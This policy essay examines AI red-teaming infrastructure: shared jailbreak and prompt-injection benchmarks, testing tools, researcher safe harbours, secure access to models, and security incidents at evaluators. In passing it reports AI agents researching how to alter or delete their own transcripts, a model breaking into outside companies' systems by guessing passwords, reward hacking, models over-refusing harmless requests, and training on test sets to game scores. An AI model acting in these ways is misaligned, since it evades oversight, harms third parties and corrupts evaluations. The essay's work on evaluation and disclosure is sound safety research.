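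The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gives American audit firms 12 months to fix problems that inspectors find in their quality controls. The inspectors' criticism stays private during that time and becomes public if the firm hasn't fixed the problem to the regulator's satisfaction by the deadline. This is similar to reporting a jailbreak privately and setting a publication date, except that the law sets the date.

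*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) draws analogies to clinical trials and aviation but warns that they are imperfect. AI capabilities change quickly, and people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about whether a patient recovered or an aircraft is fit to fly. These differences are a strong reason not to copy the certificates regulators issue for aircraft. They matter less for a duty to respond to findings, because a developer can respond to a finding without agreeing with it.

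A workable rule might give the developer 15 working days to accept a serious finding or reject it with reasons, then let the finder retest any fix. Unresolved findings would become public after three months, since a developer may release several models in the 12 months that auditors get. The duty to reply would have to be limited to findings that are above a set severity or confirmed by a recognised evaluator or coordinator. Otherwise anyone with an AI model could send a developer thousands of trivial reports, each requiring a reply.

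## Sharing attack data, test sets and software

The ten people testing the 40-hour claim need ten break-in tasks, a practice network, software that runs the assistant and records what it does, a judge, and a way to search thousands of transcripts. A team testing another company's assistant a month later will need the same things and probably build most of them again. Sharing them would save both teams money and make their results easier to compare. But a test loses value once developers have trained models on it, and some attacks are too dangerous to publish.

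### How much work teams repeat

The published figures allow only a rough estimate of the time teams spend setting up benchmarks. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined 31 benchmarks for jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucination released between ChatGPT's launch and November 2024. Only 39% had code that ran without modification. Two researchers each tried all 27 public code repositories, which took more than 220 hours in total, or about four hours per attempt. At that rate, 100 teams setting up five such benchmarks each would spend about 2,000 hours, roughly one person's working year.

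That isn't much for a whole field. The worse problem is that each team repairs broken code in its own way, so two teams can get different scores for the same model on supposedly the same test.

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) claims that testers spend more time connecting attacks, targets and judges than probing the target. The paper presents a tool meant to solve this problem, which is a reason to exaggerate it, but the tool did run 7,727 trials in about three hours with no human-written code. As AI agents take over more of this programming, sharing software will save less money than it used to, and sharing attacks and well-checked tasks will save relatively more.

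Attacks are expensive to collect. Gray Swan has paid more than $1 million in prizes since September 2024 and gathered 8.5 million conversations. If five organisations each ran contests on that scale, they would spend more than $5 million on prizes and find many of the same attacks.

Sharing does little to reduce the cost of running the models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that the team used about $400,000 in free API credits while investigating the Hugging Face breach. A library of old attacks would have saved little of that.

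### The main shared test sets

| Collection | Content | Use today |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's red-team transcripts (2022) | 38,961 conversations between crowdworkers and early assistants, with the attackers' ratings | Studying how ordinary people attack a chatbot |
| HarmBench (2024) | 400 harmful behaviours to request | Trying out a new tool, or comparing it with older work |
| JailbreakBench (2024) | 100 harmful requests, a leaderboard and a scoring procedure | Quick trial runs |
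| AgentDojo (2024) | 97 everyday tasks for an agent and 629 prompt-injection cases | Learning to build an injection test |
| MLCommons AILuminate | More than 24,000 requests per language | Comparing how chatbots answer plain harmful requests |
| MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 (2026) | 264 requests, rewritten with 12 known attacks | Measuring how far known attacks weaken a model |

The collections from 2022 and 2024 are obsolete as measures of a current model's safety. All four carry the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, so developers have had years to train on them. Researchers still use them, partly because other researchers have. In *AJAR*, Dou and Yang (2026) ran 200 HarmBench requests against a small Llama model from 2024. That is a reasonable way to compare two attack tools, but it shows almost nothing about the assistants people use now.

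For current models, evaluators rely more on newer public sets, private sets and repeated contests. Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) built *FORTRESS* to test safeguards against misuse that threatens national security and public safety, because they thought existing benchmarks often failed to do so. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes an index that combines FORTRESS with three other public evaluations and the company's own adversarial test. The index tests open-weight models without safety filters and closed models through their developers' services. Models also lose points for refusing harmless requests.

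MLCommons, a consortium that runs shared benchmarks, published the most ambitious of the new test sets in October. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent eight open-weight models each request twice, once plainly and once inside a known jailbreak. The jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe replies from 11.08% to 18.65%. They call this difference of 7.57 percentage points the resilience gap. The test covers only single messages, so it can't show how an agent would behave or whether an attacker who persisted over several messages would succeed.

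Shared test sets let people with few resources run large tests. For *Responsible AI Model Evaluations*, Naik (2026) used the openly licensed RedBench set to run 26,500 evaluations of seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google over nine weeks. Writing the requests from scratch would probably have taken much of that time.

### Open testing software

| Tool | Maker | What goes in | What comes out |
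|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | UK AISI | Tasks, a procedure for attempting them and a scoring rule | A log of every message, tool call and score, with a viewer |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | A goal, a target and an attack strategy | Recorded conversations with scores |
| garak | Nvidia | A model and a selection of ready-made probes | A report of which probes succeeded |
| Petri | Anthropic | A scenario described in ordinary language | Scored transcripts of an AI auditor testing the target, often with simulated tools |
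| Docent | Transluce | Finished agent transcripts | Summaries and groups of similar behaviour, linked to the passages that show it |

These tools have different uses, and a team may need several. PyRIT and garak are mainly for running attacks, Petri for exploring how a model behaves in a scenario, and Docent for reading the results. Inspect is the most general, and Petri runs on top of it.

Testers who use any of them still need a good judge. *AMT-X* (2026) criticises PyRIT and garak for leaving the verdict to a generic scorer. A tester can substitute a stricter scorer such as StrongREJECT, which uses a written rubric to score how harmful a reply is. According to *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), the StrongREJECT work found that many apparent jailbreaks had produced empty or incoherent replies.

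The choice of tool also affects the result. Dou and Yang ran the same attack, which escalates gradually over a conversation, through PyRIT and through their own tool, AJAR. It succeeded on 87.5% of the 200 requests with PyRIT and 91.0% with AJAR, but the outcome differed between the tools on 37 requests. Some of those differences may be due to chance. Even so, other teams need more than the name of an attack to repeat a test.

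### One small test from start to finish

Suppose a hospital group wants to know whether an AI assistant will help its staff steal patient records. (The test and its results are invented.) A tester using Inspect starts with a file of 20 harmful requests and 20 harmless ones that look similar, such as a question about reporting a stolen laptop. Each row contains an identifier, the request and the correct behaviour (refuse or answer).

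The tester then writes a solver, Inspect's name for the steps that lead from a request to a reply. This solver rewrites each request with a known technique and sends it to the assistant in five separate conversations, producing 200 replies.

A second model scores each reply from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full help). The tester counts a 4 or 5 as help, as Dou and Yang did. Inspect saves everything in a log.

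The scorer counts 12 of the 100 replies to harmful requests as help. The tester reads those 12 and a sample of the other 88, and rejects three of the 12 because they only repeat the question, which leaves nine, or 9%. According to the log, all nine came from two requests, so the assistant's weakness is narrow rather than general. The assistant also refused 15 of the 100 harmless attempts, which the hospital's staff would find annoying.

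With the log, another team could rescore all 200 replies using a better judge without paying to query the assistant again. It could also decide for itself whether the two requests were harmful, and neither would be possible with the 9% figure alone.

### Objections to sharing attacks

Published attacks become less useful as tests over time. Three of the five larger models in the MLCommons test gave fewer unsafe replies to attacks than to plain requests. Maple and colleagues don't yet know why, but the models may be refusing any prompt in the form of a well-known jailbreak, whatever it contains. Such a model would look robust on this benchmark but might still fail against a new attack.

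Old attacks are still useful for checking that a developer hasn't reintroduced a flaw it once fixed. If a two-year-old jailbreak works on a new model, that is alarming, but its failure is little evidence that the model resists current attacks. Evaluators need new attacks to measure that, and contests supply them in large numbers. Gray Swan's *Latest News* reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models in a single prompt-injection contest. Gray Swan published the results in March 2026.

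Public test sets also end up in training data, sometimes for good reasons. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) turned HarmBench requests into between 830 and 1,330 training examples, then used HarmBench again to choose among the trained models. It rightly measured the final jailbreak rate on other sets, but a model trained this way will probably do better on HarmBench than on unfamiliar requests. A developer that cares mainly about its score could deliberately train on a test set to raise that score without fixing the underlying weakness.

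Private test questions make both problems less likely. MLCommons splits AILuminate into a public practice set and a private official one. If a model does much better on the practice set, its developer has probably tuned it to those questions.

However, an evaluator who tests a closed model through its developer's API sends every private question to the developer's servers, and the developer could save the questions and train on them. A contract can forbid this, but the evaluator should also replace some of the questions in every round.

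The most serious objection to sharing data is that it helps attackers, though how much depends on what the data contains. A list of forbidden requests is seldom much use to criminals, who already know what they want, although in biology the question itself can contain a clue. A working jailbreak is useful to attackers until the developer blocks it, while full instructions for making a pathogen stay dangerous even after the jailbreak is blocked. Yet Chu and colleagues found that some benchmarks publish replies from successful jailbreaks with no warning or access control. A more careful team would publish most of the requests, hold back the jailbreaks until developers had blocked them, and never release the most dangerous replies.

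Testers can sometimes avoid the problem by using a harmless target. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), an AI attacker tried to extract a made-up secret from each model. The researchers released the transcripts, the testing software and checksums (short codes computed from files that reveal later changes to them), so outsiders can check the work in detail. Some of the tricks might still extract real secrets.

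### Four ways to release attack data

| Design | What outsiders can check | Main weakness | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | Everything | Developers can train on it and attackers can copy it | Software, harmless targets and old attacks |
| Delayed release | Everything, eventually | The models may be obsolete by then | Jailbreaks that developers have fixed |
| Vetted access | Approved researchers can repeat the test | Someone has to decide whom to approve, and data can leak | Working attacks and realistic agent tasks |
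| Private questions, public scores | Calculations based on the published scores | Readers have to trust whoever holds the questions | Comparing new models |

A project can give different readers different levels of access. Maple and colleagues publish scores and methods, withhold the attack prompts, templates and code, and reserve the underlying evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. This is better than asking readers to rely on trust alone. However, MLCommons consults industry partners before deciding what to publish, and employees of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia helped write the paper. An auditor chosen without those companies' involvement would be more convincing.

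Delaying the release of attack data works best when the developer's fix also blocks similar attacks. UK AISI kept finding jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 similar to ones that OpenAI had blocked, so publishing an old jailbreak may still show an attacker where to look. Whoever sets the release date should first ask testers to try variations of the attack on the current model.

### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

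Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker is the largest recent example of publishing test scores while keeping the questions private. It has 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks. Gray Swan draws attacks for its tests from 19 public contests, in which people attacked 147 models in 8.5 million conversations. It keeps the benchmark questions private so that they stay out of training data, but releases the charts and their data under a licence that lets anyone reuse them with credit.

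Outsiders can recalculate averages from that data and see how uncertain the scores are. For example, Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5's reward-hacking rate of 4.1%, so a small difference between two models' rates is weak evidence that one is better. Gray Swan also keeps a public record of changes and invites reports of errors.

Without the questions and replies, though, readers can't tell whether a test covers the right dangers or how often its judge is wrong. They can compare the rankings with those in FAR.AI's leaderboard or the Artificial Analysis index. Agreement would be somewhat reassuring, but it wouldn't rule out a mistake common to all of them. Gray Swan is one of the partners supporting the list of risks that Artificial Analysis published with its index, so the two organizations aren't entirely separate.

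Gray Swan has commercial ties to the companies it ranks. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection sponsored the $300,000 in prizes for its largest contest. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises private red-teaming, raw records of attack attempts and training to make models safer. A developer that bought all three might do better on the public tests because it had seen similar attacks.

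Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a site critical of the company. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest reward-hacking rate on the tracker.

None of this is evidence that Gray Swan has altered a score, and some of its results reflect badly on its partners. Google DeepMind is a client and a sponsor, yet Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest reward-hacking rate. Gray Swan is developing 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest model to break in the November contest. Faisal also reports that Gray Swan funds its own public evaluations and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. Any such policy should state whether paying clients can get attacks that also appear in the public tests.

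Two additions would let outsiders verify much more without exposing the current questions. An auditor with no ties to the developers could score a random sample of questions and replies and publish how often its scores matched the original ones. Gray Swan could also publish a checksum for each question set when first using it, then release the questions when retiring the set. Readers could use the checksum to confirm that nobody had changed the questions.

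### What a shared non-profit collection would need

A non-profit could hold attacks from many organisations and share them with evaluators who can't afford to run contests. It would need a common record format, which is the easiest part. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes a tool that loads about 7,000 harmful prompts from sixteen collections. For each attempt, it records the original request, the rewritten version, the reply and the judge's verdict.

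A shared collection should include failed attempts too. Each record should give the model version, settings, harness, judge, cost, every action an agent took, and the instructions given to the attackers. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that changing only the instructions to an automated red team changed the attacks it produced and the harms it uncovered. Agents under test must not be able to edit the record. In the Hugging Face incident, METR found agents researching how to alter or delete their transcripts.

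Inspect's log format would be a sensible starting point, since UK AISI already maintains it and other tools build on it. The collection would have to add fields for who may see a record, who found the attack, and when the affected developers learned of it.

Governance is harder, because someone must decide who gets access to working attacks. Developers need to know about a jailbreak to fix it, but they shouldn't get the private test questions or a veto over who else gets access to attacks. A board could include developers as a minority, publish its reasons for refusing an applicant, and let the applicant appeal to someone outside the organisation. It should send new jailbreaks to the affected companies, perhaps through the kind of disclosure hub that Longpre and colleagues proposed, before sharing them with anyone else.

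Donations could plausibly pay for this. Four contests a year with $300,000 in prizes each would cost $1.2 million. Ten staff at $200,000 each would add $2 million, and running models would add $800,000, for a total of $4 million a year. The staffing and computing figures are guesses, and realistic agent tasks could push them up, but METR's donors recently committed many times $4 million.

If developers contribute money, they should commit it to a common fund for several years at a time, so that none can withdraw it after a bad result. They could also donate attacks, such as old sets of jailbreaks. A developer gives up little by sharing a set it has already trained its models against, and an evaluator at a small university could use the set to check whether other companies' models have the same flaws.

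## Letting more evaluators take part

Free attacks and testing software don't help an evaluator whose account the developer suspends. The ten people testing the 40-hour claim have the developer's permission, but a university researcher who tried the same attacks without it would probably be breaking the terms of service, and might lose their account or be sued.

### What keeps competent researchers out

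*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection, Midjourney and Cohere. At least six of the seven companies prohibited much of what red-teamers do, such as jailbreaking a model. The paper reports cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney doing so most often. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied protected work, and gave no reason. Replacing lost subscriptions can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and the company may also ban their credit card and email address.

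Enforcement was often lax, especially at OpenAI, but researchers couldn't count on that. Some studied milder subjects than the ones they thought important, or shared their findings only with friends. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who had gone ahead with their research, so it can't show how many others gave up.

The legal risk is hard to judge. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access, and it lets companies sue. In *Van Buren* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the Act by ruling that people entitled to access information don't break it merely by having an improper purpose. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a study supported by the Mozilla Foundation, says that a researcher who types prompts into a legitimate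 account has arguably only breached a contract, but it calls the legal position unclear. EU law requires member states to criminalise attacks on computer systems but only encourages them to spare good-faith researchers. Doctoral students probably won't accept this risk, though a professor backed by a university's lawyers may.

Testing also costs money, because evaluators have to send many prompts. In 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Inflection let researchers apply for subsidised use of their models. A decision took about four weeks at Anthropic and four to six at OpenAI, which is a long wait when developers release several models a year.

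Developers also decide whom to invite. Harrington and Vermeulen found that developers mostly brought in outsiders before a release to study risks that were already company priorities. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helped applicants, and that those without connections might never get a reply.

Finally, anyone who wants access to an unreleased model has to keep it secret. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) shows how much work this takes. METR gives each non-public model a codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the people evaluating the model can see its replies. New staff practise deflecting awkward questions, and METR warns them against betting on prediction markets where they may have inside information. Outside experts give regular advice, and METR tests or audits its security at least once a year.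 Few university departments could do all this for one project.

### Two promises to researchers

Longpre and colleagues propose that developers promise researchers both legal protection and protection from account suspension.

Under the legal safe harbour, a company wouldn't sue anyone who did research in good faith and followed its disclosure rules. It would treat the testing as authorised under computer-crime law and waive any terms of service that forbid it. If somebody else sued the researcher, the company would state that the research was done in good faith.

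Under the technical safe harbour, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. It would offer a transparent appeals process and reinstate anyone it had wrongly suspended. Without this promise, a company could end a project by suspending the researchers' accounts, without going to court.

In return, researchers would test only the systems covered by the rules, avoid harming users and leave other people's data alone. They would report flaws promptly and keep the details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

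Researchers' good faith would be judged afterwards by what they did. Someone who gets malware instructions from a model, reports the flaw and waits 90 days to publish would qualify, but anyone who sells the instructions would not, even a professor. The company couldn't be the only judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were in 2024, when their policies reserved "final and sole discretion" over it.

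A court could settle a lawsuit, but a researcher whose account has been suspended needs a faster decision. One option is for universities or non-profits to approve researchers in advance, give them access through the institution's own access keys, and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers studying Meta's social media data. The other option is to let researchers appeal a suspension, ideally to independent reviewers.

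Advance approval suits planned projects better than appeals do, because a researcher who wins an appeal after two months may find that the developer has replaced the model. But a university that is held responsible for every misuse may approve only the least risky proposals, and some good testers don't belong to a university. Developers should offer both routes, with a deadline of perhaps ten working days for appeals.

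Neither promise binds prosecutors. Producing some kinds of images is a crime whatever the motive, so only governments can protect people who test whether AI systems will generate them.

### What developers have adopted

A draft of the proposal prompted OpenAI to extend its safe harbour from security research to academic research on model safety, though the company didn't make fully clear what that covered. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still reported that none of the seven developers offered comprehensive protection. It relied on the 2024 review, so it isn't separate evidence about 2025.

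In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that any of its customers can adopt. HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that the promise builds on the US Justice Department's 2022 decision not to prosecute good-faith security research. The table compares it with the 2024 proposal, based on HackerOne's announcement and its *Safe Harbor* guidance.

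| Question | 2024 proposal | HackerOne's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Will the company sue? | Not over good-faith research that follows its disclosure rules | Not over good-faith AI research |
| Do the terms of service still apply? | The company waives those that forbid the research | The company grants limited exemptions |
| What if someone else sues? | The company makes it known that the research was in good faith | The company supports the researcher |
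| Can the researcher lose the account? | The company tries to avoid this, hears appeals and corrects mistakes | The framework makes no stated promise |
| Who judges good faith? | Someone other than the company alone | The two sides try to agree, then look to best practice |

HackerOne's policy improves on the older ones by barring companies from withdrawing protection retroactively, but it doesn't specify who decides when a company and an evaluator still disagree about best practice. A bigger gap is that it doesn't promise evaluators that their accounts won't be suspended, because the examples from 2024 involved suspended accounts rather than lawsuits over AI testing.

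Companies have to opt in to HackerOne's AI safe harbour, whereas its older safe harbour, for conventional security research, is on by default in new programmes. The announcement lists Anthropic as a HackerOne customer but names no AI developer as an adopter of the AI safe harbour. Researchers should check a company's programme page for the AI safe harbour badge before they start.

Developers have moved faster on bounties. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for abuse and safety risks that don't count as security vulnerabilities. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* notes that Anthropic and Google run similar programmes. A researcher whose topic falls outside a bounty's rules still needs a safe harbour.

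### Matching security to access

A safe harbour covers people who test products they can already use. Deeper access needs other protections, because an evaluator could leak material that customers never see. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sets out an Access–Risk Matrix for deciding what precautions each kind of access requires. The paper was written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank.

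RUSI consulted 39 experts, mainly through three online workshops between October and December 2025. They included evaluators, red-teamers, security specialists, policy experts and people from AI developers. Participants commented on drafts of the matrix between workshops, and they and other specialists reviewed the paper in early 2026. Google supported the project. The matrix covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private.

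Each row of the matrix is a kind of access and each column is a risk. A rating of "high" means the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder to cause without it. "Medium" means the access helps, and "low" means it contributes little or indirectly.

| What the evaluator can reach | Risks rated high |
|---|---|
| The model's replies to prompts | Jailbreaks |
| Model internals, read only | Theft of the model; accidental exposure |
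| Model internals, with the power to change them | Tampering; jailbreaks; harmful use; access that outlasts the test |
| System settings | None |
| Training data | Copying of the developer's methods; accidental exposure |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure |
| Connected tools and software | Access that outlasts the test |
| Computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials; access that outlasts the test |

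Letting evaluators change a model carries the most risk, because an evaluator, or someone who has stolen an evaluator's account, could remove its safeguards or plant a hidden weakness. Even letting evaluators read test results carries some risk, since an attacker may be able to use them to find weak defences.

Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative. The ratings aren't probabilities, and they don't compare evaluators with ordinary customers. Prompting is rated "high" for jailbreaks, but anyone with an account can prompt the model, so one more tester adds little risk. Most of the incidents in the paper didn't involve evaluators, but one involved outside researchers. Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network.

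The paper divides its precautions into technical, procedural and contractual ones. Developers are responsible for all the technical ones, such as secure computing environments and credentials that expire automatically. Developers and evaluators share nearly all the others, including staff vetting, security training, reporting breaches and deleting data. The table of precautions has no separate row for tampering, although it is one of the main dangers of the riskiest kind of access. Testing fine-tuning in a sandbox, which the paper recommends as a precaution against jailbreaks, would also help against tampering, as would destroying the altered copy of the model afterwards.

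### A university team asks for a model with fewer safeguards

Suppose five university researchers want to know how much a developer's cyber filters reduce the help its assistant gives attackers. They need access to the normal assistant and a copy with the filters off. They plan to run 100 tasks ten times on each version, for a total of 2,000 runs. At $5 a run, the runs would cost $10,000, which is 40% of the $25,000 that Microsoft gave one university lab.

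The team needs only the assistant's replies, so the first row of the matrix applies. It rates harmful use, stolen credentials and lingering access as medium risks for both the normal assistant and the unfiltered copy. But a stolen key to the unfiltered copy is more dangerous, because it gives the thief a much more willing hacking assistant than the one any customer can buy. In its own security rules, METR (2026) puts keys to models without production safeguards in a more sensitive class than keys to public models. The developer should therefore treat theft of a key to the unfiltered copy as a high risk.

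A reasonable agreement might say:

- The five researchers log in with hardware security keys, from machines that can reach only the model and a practice network.
- Access ends automatically after six weeks or $10,000 of use, and the developer keeps both versions unchanged until then.
- The team gets no weights, training data or power to retrain the model, because its question doesn't require them.
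- The team reports a breach within 24 hours, and gives the developer 90 days to fix a dangerous flaw before publishing the details.
- The developer can pause a run that looks dangerous but has to give its reason, and an outside reviewer settles any dispute within ten working days.

If the university can't protect the unfiltered copy, the team could test the normal assistant on campus and do the other 1,000 runs in a secure facility elsewhere. The developer would have a good reason to refuse to send the key to an insecure campus, but not to reject the whole study.

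### Who would have to act, and what it would cost

Each arrangement in the table removes a different barrier.

| Arrangement | Likely cost | Who must act | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidised model use | Low for a large developer | Developers donate use, and an outside body awards it | Donors can exclude awkward subjects |
| Shared secure facility | High | A government or large donor pays, and developers connect their models | Attackers have one valuable target |
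| Common vetting | Low | Several developers accept the same checks | One wrong refusal can shut a researcher out everywhere |
| Accreditation | Moderate | An independent body sets requirements and inspects evaluators | Small teams may not be able to afford it |
| Pooled funding | As much as contributors will pay | Donors or developers contribute, and an independent board awards grants | Money doesn't guarantee access |
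| Access through government | Low to moderate | A government negotiates or legislates | Officials may favour their own priorities |

Subsidised use is the easiest to expand. The US National AI Research Resource, a public programme that gives researchers computing power and access to models, already distributes donations from developers. Harrington and Vermeulen report that OpenAI gave it $1.25 million in credits for work including safety and evaluation, enough for 125 projects like the one above. Anthropic also gave credits, but not for research on model safety. Donors shouldn't be able to exclude safety research, because it is the research most likely to embarrass them.

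A secure facility costs far more. If its staff cost $2 million a year, as in the budget for the shared attack collection, and 40 teams used it annually, staffing would cost $50,000 per team, five times the cost of the models in the example. Rent and equipment would add to that. This is poor value for testing public chatbots, but could be good value for testing unfiltered or unreleased models, because each team would otherwise have to build its own protections.

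Having one shared body vet researchers for all developers would save time. If 50 teams each applied to six developers and each check took ten hours, the developers would spend 3,000 hours on checks, while a shared body would spend 500. These figures, like those for the facility, are guesses. OpenAI already vets security researchers for access to more permissive models through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, but Hurel and colleagues point out that it covers only cybersecurity. Researchers refused by a shared body would need a right of appeal, as with the attack collection.

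Accreditation could cover both security and skill at testing, though passing a check of one wouldn't show much about the other. METR had a SOC 2 Type I certification, which means an outside auditor had examined the design of its security controls as of a particular date. Attackers still stole one of its keys in March. A certificate is a reasonable minimum for sensitive access, but requiring one from every tester would keep out the small teams this reform is supposed to help.

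Pooled funding works best when it comes with access. A team with a $50,000 grant still can't test an unreleased model unless the developer agrees. Governments can help secure access, but voluntary agreements may not be enough. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta agreed in 2023 to let UK AISI test models before release, but by April 2024 all three had released models without letting it test them first, according to Harrington and Vermeulen. Companies reportedly feared setting a precedent for other countries. The institute now tests many models before release, so persistence helped, but a legal power like the European Commission's doesn't depend on companies agreeing to cooperate.

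Developers could start by making the two safe-harbour promises, which need no new institution. They could then donate access to their public products, which an outside body would award to researchers who can't afford to pay for testing. A secure facility should come later and serve only the projects that need one.

### Objections to wider access

Criminals could pose as researchers. The rules of the legal safe harbour largely deal with this problem, because anyone who sells a jailbreak or keeps it secret has broken them and loses protection. Protecting accounts from suspension is riskier, because a criminal's prompts look much the same as a researcher's to a developer's monitors, and a criminal can do harm for as long as the account stays open. Advance approval and spending limits reduce this risk, but an approved researcher could still be dishonest or have a key stolen.

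One objection to letting more evaluators take part is that they could leak the model. Developers can prevent most of this risk by keeping the weights on their own servers, so that evaluators never have a copy. Someone could still train an imitation on the model's replies, though limits on the number of requests slow this down. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this, but it required only access to OpenAI's API, so keeping evaluators out wouldn't have prevented it.

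Hazardous findings are harder to contain, because a researcher who learns a dangerous method can't unlearn it. Vetting, private reporting and small teams reduce the chance of a leak. For the most dangerous biological topics, a developer has good reason to admit only a few specialists.

More evaluators will also produce more weak tests, and a company could advertise a weak test that found nothing. Accreditation, full reporting, and checking whether testers can break a system known to be flawed all reduce this problem. A company could still quote a weak result, but when access is open, a better team can repeat the test and contradict it.

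A careless evaluator can also harm people who never agreed to take part. Willison (2026) relays a report that Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May during a test conducted by the security company Irregular. In one case, the model guessed passwords until it got in. HackerOne's safe harbour covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls, so it wouldn't protect a tester from claims by the owners of other systems. Isolated test networks reduce the danger, provided someone checks the isolation.

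The objection with the best recent evidence is that evaluators' own security may be weak. In March 2026, a METR researcher ran AI agents on a personal server, through an app written largely by AI. A flaw in the app silently turned off its login check. An attacker found the server, asked an agent for its key to a developer's public models and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used credits worth about $600,000, which the developer had given METR for free. METR didn't notice at first because its own tests use so many credits. It also had no way to set a spending limit on the key.

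In May, attackers who seemed to want money, and perhaps access to frontier models, began probing METR's public systems and trying to trick its staff. Around the same time, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer made unpublished data accessible, including some from sensitive models. METR believes nobody took sensitive information in either incident. It has since hired a security lead, separated its public services from its internal systems and added spending alerts where it could.

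These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it, and few small evaluators could afford them all. A shared facility would spare them the expense, but attackers would have more reason to target it, so it would need its own outside testers. An independent researcher found the bug in METR's transcript viewer and reported it privately, and METR paid a bounty.
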